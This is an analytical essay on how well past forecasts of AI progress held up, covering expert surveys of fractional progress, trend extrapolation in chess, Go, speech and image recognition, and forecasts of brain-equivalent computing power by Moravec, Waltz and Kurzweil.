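Most of the answers fall between 5% and 10%. The clearest exception is constraint satisfaction, which means finding a combination that meets every condition, such as a school timetable without clashes. In the 1990s, computers were already better at this than people.

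The opening summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists one respondent who saw acceleration, but the table on the same page lists four. Somebody probably wrote the summary in 2014 or early 2015, when only Dollar had reported acceleration, and did not update it as more answers came in. All three replies from 2012 that addressed the pace of progress described it as steady. The last three replies, from 2015 and 2016, all described acceleration in the previous two to five years. The respondents worked in different subfields, so the comparison is rough, but this is the pattern one would expect if AI progress had sped up from about 2012.

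### What five per cent in twenty years implies

If a subfield covers 5% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years at the same pace, which leaves 380 years to go. An estimate of 10% leaves 180 years, 20% leaves 80, and 1% leaves 1,980. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

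In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, later ran this calculation on all of Hanson's answers. The median was 372 years from 2020, which would put human-level AI in 2392. This figure is less precise than it sounds, because it depends on the typical expert having said 5%. For a person who said 5% in 2012, the formula gives 380 more years, or 372 counted from 2020. If the typical expert had said 10%, the figure would have been 172.

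The result is even more sensitive to changes of pace. Covering 5% in 20 years means an average of 0.25 percentage points a year. Suppose that the rate starts there and then grows smoothly, doubling at a fixed interval:

| Yearly rate of progress | Years to cover the remaining 95% |
|---|---|
| Constant | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 76 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 48 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 29 |
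| Doubles every 2 years | 14 |

The figure of 14 years is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a two-year doubling in this quantity. But it shows how little an expert might notice early on. After six years of such growth, the subfield would have covered about 10% of the distance, compared with 6.5% at a constant rate, a difference too small to see by eye. It would have covered 27% after ten years and about 50% after twelve, and the other half would take a little over two years.

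Assuming a constant rate of progress is also less of a cautious middle course than it appears, because it assumes that computing power will keep growing as it did over the twenty years the experts were judging. The power available to researchers grew perhaps a thousandfold in that time. At a constant rate, the remaining 95% would take nineteen more twenty-year periods, or 380 years, and a thousandfold increase in each period would multiply computing power by 10^57, which no physical machine could provide. So either the remaining distance needs far less growth in computing than the first 5% would suggest, or progress will fall below the constant rate long before the 380 years are up.

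### The same kind of question in 2016

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that when researchers gave a date for human-level AI, they typically put it thirty or forty years away, but their answers about past progress implied centuries. One possible explanation was that people who think about the details of their own project (the inside view) usually underestimate how long it will take, while Hanson's question made them look at the record (the outside view). But Grace also thought that his small sample might have landed on slow subfields, or that Hanson, who asked his questions in conversation, somehow inspired agreement or modesty. The answers did match an estimate he had already published. She wanted a larger survey to find out.

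In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which was larger than Hanson's survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to roughly human-level ability at the tasks studied there had been covered since they started. AI Impacts extrapolated from 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out people who thought their area had already reached that level. Of all respondents, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, whereas only four of the nine people who answered Hanson's question about pace had reported acceleration.

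| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

The median of 36 years for all respondents is very close to the dates researchers in the same survey gave when asked directly about human-level AI. This largely resolved the puzzle that Grace described, at least for the group as a whole. But it was now unclear why two surveys with nearly the same question had produced medians that differed by a factor of ten.

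### Why the two surveys disagree

In a 2020 email to AI Impacts, Hanson attributed the gap to having asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Restricting the 2016 answers in the same way raises the median from 36 years to 142, which closes a good part of the gap. However, only eight people qualified, so two or three different answers could have changed the median substantially.

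It is also unclear why longer careers should go with longer forecasts. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may find small advances more impressive than they are. Another possibility is that people say something like "15%" whatever the period. If three researchers with 5, 15 and 25 years in their fields had all given that answer in 2016, the formula would have produced forecasts of 24, 81 and 138 years, close to the survey's medians of 24, 86 and 142. The three careers and the 15% are invented, so the match is partly luck. But the example shows that the apparent effect of seniority could come entirely from applying a similar percentage to a longer career.

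Real acceleration would produce much the same answers as a habit of picking similar numbers. If nearly all the progress in a field came in the last five years, a newcomer and a veteran would both have seen it and could both truthfully report 15%. The newcomer's answer would then be the better guide to the current pace. The survey's medians fit both explanations, but the 67% who reported acceleration make it more plausible that at least some of the effect was real.

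The choice of subfields mattered too. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, and nobody in the 2016 survey named either as their area. By 2016 machine learning was moving faster than most other parts of AI, so a survey restricted to it was likely to produce shorter forecasts. The restriction would make the forecasts too optimistic if human-level AI needs the slower areas to advance separately, but not if machine learning can take over their problems.

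In the 2016 survey, the answers of people who named a broad area, such as machine learning as a whole, implied 32 years to human-level performance, while the answers of those who named a narrow one, such as robotics, implied 44. The broad estimate should be at least as long as the typical narrow one, because a whole area can't reach human level until its parts do. (AI Impacts' counts of the two groups, 69 and 70, add up to more than the 107 answers, so one of them may be wrong.) Perhaps those who named a broad area were thinking of its most famous successes, while roboticists were thinking of problems they had recently failed to solve.

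The most serious problem is that "distance to human level" has no unit. For example, a speech recogniser might have got 40% of words wrong twenty years ago and get 20% wrong now, while people get 5% wrong. An expert who counts percentage points would say the field has covered 20 of the 35 points it needed, or 57%, and will need another 15 years at that pace. An expert who counts halvings of the error rate would say it has achieved one of the three it needed (40 to 20, 20 to 10, 10 to 5), or 33%, and will need another 40 years. An expert who cares only about whether anyone would use the program might say it has made no progress.

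The scale also affects what people call acceleration. Grace suggests that some researchers may expect steady exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration. An expert who measures progress by counting halvings could truthfully report "5%, steady", and Hanson's formula would then represent an exponential process as a straight line.

Some of the answers Hanson received show how loose the scale was. In 2013 Cardie estimated that language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, and in 2016 Kautz put language at 10%, also over twenty years. At a constant rate, 80 years would remain by Cardie's estimate and 180 by Kautz's. Rossi thought that constraint reasoning had covered only 10% of the distance and was slowing down, though Faltings and Kautz both placed constraint satisfaction, a closely related subject, beyond human ability. Presumably she meant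 something harder than solving a precisely stated problem, such as working out which constraints matter.

Even the remaining gap between Hanson's 372 years and the 2016 veterans' 142 comes from a small difference in people's answers. For someone with exactly twenty years in the field, 142 years corresponds to an answer of about 12%, compared with the 5% that produced Hanson's median. Probably no one can tell by introspection whether a field has come 5% or 12% of the way to something that doesn't exist yet.

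### The answers against the systems of 2025 and 2026

At a constant rate of progress, Cardie's answer implies human-level language processing in 2093, and Kautz's implies it in 2196. The language models of 2025 and 2026 converse at length, translate, summarise long documents and answer hard questions about them, including many of the deeper kind that Norvig thought were still far off. They also make confident mistakes that a careful person would not, so people can reasonably disagree about whether they have reached human level in general. But Hanson's rule was to judge a field as researchers conceived it at the start. In the mid-1990s, language researchers were working on tasks such as parsing sentences, translating news and extracting facts from text, and current systems do most of these about as well as a competent person, or better.

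On that reading, AI covered most of the remaining distance in language in roughly ten years. Closing the whole gap by 2026, from Kautz's 10% in 2016, would have required the yearly rate of progress to double about every 19 months. Kautz's remark that progress in language had accelerated in the previous five years was therefore a much better guide to what followed than his percentage.

Dollar estimated under 1% progress in robotic grasping over twenty years, which implies a wait of roughly 2,000 years or more, but also noticed that progress was accelerating. Robots now pick mixed goods out of warehouse bins, and by 2025 experimental ones were tidying kitchens they had never been in before, though more slowly and clumsily than a person. Handling unfamiliar objects reliably remained difficult. For the reasons above, this progress is hard to express as a percentage, but it is surely more than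 another 1%.

Hanson's respondents were better at ranking these subfields than at predicting their timing. They placed constraint satisfaction first, language well ahead of most of the others, and grasping near the bottom, and that order still holds. Three subfields are a small sample, but ranking should be easier because it only requires knowing which problems are harder, not how the pace of progress will change.

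The extrapolations also treated each subfield as if it advanced by itself. Hall put progress toward human level at less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Husfeldt put it at less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand. At those rates, both would be thousands of years from human level. Language models now tutor students and explain things in plain words, although a model's explanation of its own answer may not match how it reached that answer. Both abilities came largely from progress in language rather than separate work on each. Grace had suggested something similar in 2015, when she listed among her possible explanations that researchers might expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills. The pace of the median subfield would then be of little use for forecasting.

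## Decades of scores in chess, speech recognition and other single tasks

Researchers have scored chess programs, speech recognisers and image classifiers by nearly the same rules for years or decades, so these scores have an agreed unit, which the experts' percentages lacked. We can therefore take the scores for one task up to an earlier date, extend their trend, and compare the forecast with what happened.

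### Chess

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points in their games, and one rated 400 points above should take about 91%. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player about 1,500. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2,882 in 2014.

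The early ratings of programs are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its figure for 1957 from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but AI Impacts, which published the paper, could not find where Moravec got it. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2,000. The rating of 2,900 for IBM's Deep Blue in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* is partly a guess. The figures below for 1970 and 1989 are round estimates from games against people.

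| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Alex Bernstein's program, the first to play complete games | 800 |
| 1970 | Leading university programs | 1,400–1,500 |
| 1980 | Best programs on large computers | 2,000 |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation, a home chess computer | 1,631 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought, forerunner of Deep Blue | 2,500 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,900 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2, on a personal computer | 2,902 |
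| 2017 | AlphaZero | Just under 3,500 |
| 2020 | Top of the Swedish rating list | 3,558 |

Grace estimates that chess programs have gained around 50 Elo points a year over the long run. At that pace, each year's best program would score about 57% against the previous year's best and 95% against the best from ten years earlier.

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage, in which Simon also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics valued. He had almost no past results to extrapolate from. By his own account, several computers had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. Going from a rating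 of 800 to champion level, about 2,700, in ten years would have required a gain of 190 points a year, nearly four times the rate that programs have sustained. Simon and Newell's own chess program, which tried to imitate how grandmasters play, needed more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's.

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½–2½ in May 1997, forty years after the lecture. It examined more than 200 million positions a second, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025).

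Extending the curve in 1980 would have given a far better forecast than Simon's. Programs had gained about 1,200 points in 23 years, or 52 a year, and the champions of the 1970s were rated about 2,750. At that rate, programs would close the remaining 750-point gap in a little over 14 years, which gives 1994. Another early chart puts a program at 1,000 in around 1950, and the same method gives 2002 or 2003 from that starting point. By the early 1990s, specialists no longer disagreed much about the outcome. *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov lost, gave him perhaps a few more years.

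One match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts prefers to date superhuman chess to 2006, when the best program on the Swedish list passed every human rating ever recorded. By that measure, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human.

Chess program ratings have risen very smoothly over the long run. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tested the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 for sudden jumps and found only one worth noting, in 2008, when ratings gained about four years' worth of progress at once. The Swedish testers had moved to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared, and both contributed to the jump. Grace, writing in 2013, saw no progress after it, but ratings later resumed their rise, and the top rating was well above 3,500 by 2020.

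Chess programs are still improving. In May 2026 CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test them, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in fast games. But ratings from different lists can't be compared. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and at 3,829 in another. The scale also has a practical ceiling. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, near-perfect programs will nearly always draw with one another, and no new program can gain much of a lead.

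Progress in Go was similar but less steady. The weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so differences in strength can be measured in stones. Grace found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, although in one series of prize matches the handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year and at another point stayed the same for three years. In 2013 a program beat a top-ranked professional with a four-stone handicap, which at a stone a year implied an even game in 2017. Programs still received four stones in 2014, but in 2016 AlphaGo, which learned from human games and from playing itself, beat Lee Sedol on even terms. That was a year earlier than the trend implied, because programs gained the last four stones in about two years.

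### Speech recognition

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a person says 20 words, and the program gets two wrong, drops one and adds one, the rate is 20%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used this measure in its tests since the late 1980s. The chart in NIST's *Speech to Text* has separate curves for different kinds of speech from 1988 to 2003, because a program that does well on one kind may do very badly on another.

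On the easiest test, in which people read sentences aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, error rates had fallen below 5% by the early 1990s. News broadcasts were harder. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest error rate of 13.5%, down by a sixth from 16.2% a year before. If the rate had kept falling by a sixth every year, it would have reached about 5% in 2003. That was a more sensible forecast than a steady fall of 2.7 points a year, which would have brought errors to zero by then, a result nobody expected.

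Telephone conversations between strangers were the hardest to transcribe, since people interrupt, mumble and restart their sentences. In the mid-1990s, ISIP, a speech laboratory at Mississippi State University, described research projects that each cut the error rate on such calls by about one percentage point. One lowered it from 46.4% to 45.3%, and another from 54.8% to 53.7%.

By 2001 the error rate was about 20%, and it seemed to stop falling there. People get 2% to 4% of words wrong. According to Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, more data and computing power made no difference, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found the situation unchanged in 2006. In *Rest in Peas*, the journalist Robert Fortner (2010) declared that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. His main argument, according to the forum user kmaclean (2010), was that sound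 alone doesn't carry enough information, even with statistics from terabytes of example phrases, so the approach of the previous twenty years had reached a dead end.

The Speech Technology column *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* replied that one might as well call aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly to the moon. This is a fair defence of the technology's usefulness, but it does not answer the claim about accuracy. A better answer was that accuracy had not quite stopped improving. By the mid-2000s, a few laboratories had cut errors on telephone speech to about 15% by combining several recognisers, though these systems were too slow for most products.

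Deep neural networks then replaced the older statistical models of how words sound. In 2011, Microsoft researchers reported that the switch reduced errors from 23.6% to 16.1% in a comparison of otherwise similar single recognisers, on telephone calls from a NIST test of 2000. The best published results on those calls kept falling:

| Year | Best word error rate on telephone calls |
|---|---|
| Around 2001 | About 20% |
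| Mid-2000s | About 15% |
| 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2016 | 5.9% |
| 2017 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 4.3% |

An observer in 2001 who saw errors halving about every four years would have forecast an error rate of 5% by about 2009, eight years too early. An observer in 2010 who believed Fortner would have forecast about 20% for 2017, four times the true figure. Fortner was right that the old models could not improve much more, but wrong about the cause, because the networks that replaced them also relied on statistics from huge numbers of examples.

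Grace describes another extrapolation, from 2003. In two studies of news broadcasts, speech recognition error rates had fallen by about the same number of percentage points each time the training data grew by the same factor. Extending that trend to zero errors suggested that a recogniser would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours in 2022, and it still made mistakes. An error rate can't go below zero, so the trend must flatten before it reaches zero.

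Professional transcribers have an error rate of about 5% on the same telephone calls, so the best systems are now about as accurate as they are on this test. The comparison is unreliable, though, because most of the test's speakers also appear in the training data, and because at such low error rates the score depends partly on which of several reasonable transcripts the marker accepts.

### Images

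In May 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted by Grace, wrote that the best programs for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly. He allowed for important exceptions, and one appeared that October.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program learned from about 1.2 million of them and then had five guesses to name the main object in each new photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In a 2013 email that Grace reproduces, the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that the field was stunned when Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15% error "when everyone else gets 25%". The winning system's error rate was 15.3% with extra training pictures and 16.4% without them.

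The last column of this table uses the Elo formula to convert the scores to points, treating each picture as a game the program wins or loses. A program that gets half the pictures right has zero points, and one that gets 76% right has 200.

| Year | Best error rate | Points on an Elo-type scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 162 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 184 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 283 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 351 |
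| 2014 | 6.7% | 458 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 573 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 604 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 655 |

The first two results showed the error rate falling by about a twelfth a year. At that pace, it would have been about 18% in 2015. The actual rate was 3.6%, lower than one well-practised person's rate of roughly 5% on the same task.

Measured in percentage points, the largest gain came in 2012, and gains generally shrank afterward. On the Elo-type scale, programs gained 99 points in 2012 and 68, 107 and 115 in the next three years, so progress stayed fast for four years before slowing. Neither scale is the correct one, but percentages make progress near the top of the scale look small, which is one reason chess, with its open-ended ratings, seems so much steadier than other tasks.

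Some plateaus appear on both scales. Grace lists accuracies for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Accuracy rose from between 60% and 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had reached only 93.2% by 2008. On the Elo-type scale, that is a gain of at least 170 points in the first three years and about 70 in the next sixteen, though the tests were not identical. Parsers using neural networks later exceeded 95%.

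The ImageNet contest ended in 2017. Researchers still test programs on its pictures, usually allowing them one guess per picture instead of five, and the best programs get about 91% right. Since a later check found mistakes in roughly 6% of the test labels, small differences between the best programs no longer mean much.

How hard the task looks depends heavily on the rules. Another team's program was only 15.8% accurate on ImageNet pictures in 2012 because it had to choose among 20,000 categories, though this was a 70% relative improvement on the previous best. Judged by that result, machine vision had made little progress, while the result from Hinton's team in the same year made the problem seem mostly solved.

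### What carried over from one task to another

AI Impacts recounts that the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote about computer chess in 1949, hoped that solving it would help with more significant problems. It helped little. Four years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, programs still got a fifth of the words in a telephone call wrong. Fourteen years after the match, the best image program failed to name the object in a quarter of photographs. Searching millions of positions a second does not help with either problem, because neither has clear rules that determine what follows from each move.

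Neural networks outperformed earlier methods on several tasks. Switching to them removed about a third of the errors in Microsoft's speech comparison, and the winning ImageNet system of 2012 made over a third fewer errors than its nearest rival. AlphaZero then used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But it needed separate training for each game, and a network trained on photographs could not transcribe speech. Because the method worked on many tasks long before any single system did, a forecaster who looked only at what each leading program could do would have underestimated how far the gains might spread.

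### Better algorithms or faster computers

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, to find out how quickly software improves. She collected existing records, such as competition results, rating lists and published comparisons of old and new programs. When the programs compared had run on identical computers, any gain had to come from the software. Otherwise, she subtracted a rough estimate of faster hardware's contribution from the total improvement.

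| Domain | Typical progress | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 13% less time per year in 2007–2009, 36% in 2009–2011 | Nearly all, since the computers barely changed |
| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points and one stone a year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
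| Operations research (planning and scheduling) | Some solvers doubled in speed each year | All, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Because speed gains multiply, they can be compared by counting doublings. If hardware became about 1,000 times faster over some period, which is ten doublings, algorithms would have added five to ten more, making the combined speed-up between about 32,000 and a million times.

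How much of the improvement in chess came from hardware and how much from software is very uncertain. Grace cites an older estimate that a program needs six times the speed to look one move deeper. In tests in the 1970s, each extra move of depth added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, so each doubling of speed was worth about 77 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware alone would have supplied 39 of the 50 points gained a year. But stronger programs gain less from each extra move of depth. Software was clearly improving too, since a later version of Rybka was about 200 points better on equal hardware than the version that led in 2006.

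The ImageNet result shows why any split of the gains between algorithms and hardware is partly arbitrary. LeCun says the winning method was his own "good old" type of network, which was already decades old. The team wrote an extremely efficient version for graphics processors, which let them train it in about a week on one machine, and then spent eight months trying tricks. The old algorithm needed the new chips, which would have done little for vision without people who knew how to use them.

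Not all of Grace's smooth curves continued. The factoring record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220 by around 2010. Had it kept growing by 5.5 digits a year, it would have passed 275 by 2020, but the record that year was 250. In machine learning, by contrast, AI Impacts noted in 2017 that progress had sped up since Grace described the field's diminishing gains.

### Whether the recorded tasks are typical

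A task gets a long record only if people can score it easily and agree on the answer. If machines also improve most easily at such tasks, the curves will overstate progress in general. Grace raised this objection to her own data and thought well-defined measures would tend to overestimate the progress people care about. Developers work to raise the score, and machine learning makes the problem worse because training needs a measure of error, so tasks without a clear score are harder to train on as well as harder to chart.

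The logic puzzles show how large the bias can be when someone picks examples after the fact. One researcher chose puzzles to illustrate how fast solvers had improved, and the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, a factor of 180,000. In the competitions of 2007 to 2011, the average time fell by 19% a year, which compounds to a factor of about four over seven years. Differences in the years and computers can't explain most of the gap. Even the hand-picked set contained one puzzle that no solver solved in any of the years tested.

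Official claims can lean the same way. According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, the US President's science advisers wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors. In Grace's broader sample, the gains from algorithms were about equal to those from processors, or smaller. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, criticized many such claims for using inadequate data or narrow problems. They instead reviewed 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, which should also capture algorithms that get little publicity.

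There is a bias in the opposite direction too. Once programs do well on a test, researchers usually drop it for a harder one, as they did when they moved from read sentences to broadcasts and telephone calls. A test that stays in use for twenty years is probably one that programs did poorly on for most of that time. This probably offsets part of the first bias for speech, but it doesn't help with work that nobody has scored, such as Husfeldt's explanations that people can understand.

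Even within a single task, the scores may cover only the part that is easy to measure. Grace gives the example of speech recognition, which is easy to measure in one setting, but it is hard to measure how many settings it works in, out of all those people care about. A recogniser that matches a professional transcriber on a clear telephone line can make several times as many errors when four people talk over each other at dinner.

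## Predictions made from the growth of computing power

Researchers cannot use past scores to predict when machines will gain abilities that nobody has scored. Some have instead forecast computing power, because almost any program can use it. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, extended the historical trend in computing per dollar, and found the year when that much computing would become affordable.

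### From the retina to a date

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that the retina picks out edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

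100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the processing done by the human retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He put the brain's volume at about 100,000 times the retina's, so by his estimate matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

In 1990 a $1,000 personal computer did 1 MIPS. Getting from there to 100 million takes 26.6 doublings. According to Moravec, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The date depends on which rate continues:

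| Doubling time | Year when $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 2043 |
| 18 months | 2030 |
| 12 months | 2017 |

Moravec expected home computers to match his estimate of the human brain's computing power before 2030. If the brain does ten times as much computing as he estimated, computers would need another 3.3 doublings in power, which would delay the date by only five years at one doubling every 18 months.

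Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he put it at about 10^12 operations per second, by comparing switching in nerve cells with switching in circuits. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he was scaling up from the retina by number of neurons instead, which gave 10^13. His essay *The Universal Robot* equates this with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million machine to reach 10^13 before 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it by 2030. He later scaled by volume, which raised the estimate to 10^14, but computers had meanwhile improved faster than he expected, so the date stayed at about 2030.

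### Waltz and Kurzweil

David Waltz, who developed AI programs for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors, did a similar calculation for a $20 million machine. The most expensive supercomputers cost that much at the time. In his essay in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Waltz used an estimate of the brain's computing power from another contributor, Jacob Schwartz. By that estimate, $20 million worth of Connection Machines fell short of a brain by a factor of 4 million. If speed rose a thousandfold every ten years, the gap would close in about 22 years, and Waltz gave 2012 as the date.

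Memory would take longer. Schwartz put the brain's memory at 4 × 10^16 bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion. The price of memory had been falling tenfold every five years, so the millionfold reduction to $20 million would take thirty years, until about 2017.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 calculations per second, higher than Moravec's estimate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. A list of his predictions in the German trade paper Computerwoche gives the year as 2020.

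### How the dates turned out

Moravec's predicted dates for hardware held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10^13 operations per second, six years before the deadline he set in 1988 and for less money than he predicted. Evidence on his $1,000 machine comes from Kurzweil, who told Science Friday that the latest computer on his own chart did 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. The chart ends in 2023, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, and its latest computer came from Google. That computer was presumably a specialised AI chip doing fairly imprecise arithmetic, while Moravec was thinking of home computers. But good graphics cards for home computers were by then within a factor of two or three of his target, so his date looks about right either way.

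The same figure falls short of Kurzweil's 10^16 by a factor of about 75. A blog essay, *Halfway to the Singularity*, also finds that he missed by two orders of magnitude. He seems to have erred by assuming that growth would accelerate. In the formula in his appendix, the doubling time shrinks from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. If he had taken the formula's value for 2000 and doubled it every 18 months, he would have forecast about 10^14 for 2023, very close to the actual figure.

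Waltz was too optimistic about price. Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, cost around $100 million and had only about a sixtieth of the computing power that Schwartz estimated for the brain. In 2017, 4 × 10^16 bytes of working memory would have cost more than $200 million, though disk storage of that capacity was cheap, as Waltz had foreseen in a footnote.

| Forecast | Hardware date | Outcome for hardware | Date for human-level ability |
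|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10 million machine before 2010 | Reached by 2004 | Within about fifty years |
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 machine before 2030 | Reached by about 2023, on special chips | About 2050 |
| Waltz, 1988 | $20 million machine, 2012 to 2017 | Missed | Well beyond 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 machine around 2023 | Missed by a factor of about 75 | 2029 |

The last column is separate because none of the three expected machines to become intelligent as soon as the hardware was powerful enough. Waltz thought that understanding the mind and writing the software would take until well after 2017, and that a finished machine might then need twenty years of learning, as a person does. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expects robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives 2029 as Kurzweil's date for a machine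 to pass a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

By October 2026 only Waltz's date had passed, and he was right that 2017 would be too early. Progress has not followed the order Moravec expected. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks, but machines could hold a conversation well before they could reliably tidy a kitchen.

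Kurzweil kept his date of 2029 even though the hardware fell short. He also told Science Friday that matching people would take "about a trillion" calculations per second, a ten-thousandth of his earlier figure, though he may have misspoken. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes about twenty years to grow 10,000-fold. The two estimates should therefore give dates about twenty years apart, so if the date is 2029 under both, the hardware calculation can't determine it.

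### Whether computing power sets the pace

Muehlhauser puts very little weight on these extrapolations. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for years, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that finds its own energy and cooperates with others to build a home. He also warns against treating expert surveys as independent support for the dates predicted from hardware growth, because the experts had probably heard of Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts.

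Moravec answered the complaint that faster computers had not produced intelligence by claiming that AI researchers had not benefited from the extra speed. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers went from sharing machines that cost millions to having their own workstations, so the power available to one program stayed at about 1 MIPS. It rose to 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances.

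Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the best one. If it depended on the typical one, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He also suspected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, were unrepresentative because they came from areas that many AI researchers had avoided for needing so much computing. Those researchers chose problems where they thought the shortage was of knowledge, which faster computers do not supply.

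Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers, each with an ordinary workstation, reach human-level AI in year 20. If seven-eighths of them lose their jobs and the money is spent on computers, the remaining 125 have enough computing power by year 17, but they would have to make all the discoveries themselves. He thought they would be too few to do enough trial and error. Hanson pointed out that the model left out the main thing, how the rate of discovery depends on both people and machines.

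From the 2010s, leading companies did roughly what Hanson had described, giving small teams enormous computers, and progress accelerated. This supports Moravec more than Hanson's objection would suggest. The knowledge that Hanson's colleagues thought they would have to write down came largely from text, and training on that much text took computing power. But progress also required methods that could use the hardware. Large supercomputers exceeded 10^14 operations per second by 2005, when nobody knew how to use one to build anything like today's language models.

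The brain estimates are weak as well. Anders Sandberg, who also commented on Moravec's paper, argued that the retina is too unusual to stand for the whole brain, and estimated 10^16 instructions per second by counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex. Moravec answered that counting signals overstates useful work, and that the retina, which has to be thin and transparent, could be more or less efficient than other tissue. His scaling by volume also uses too small a retina. He describes it as less than a centimetre square, but anatomists put its area at about eleven square centimetres. With the corrected area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is about 3,000 times the retina's volume, and his estimate drops to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second.

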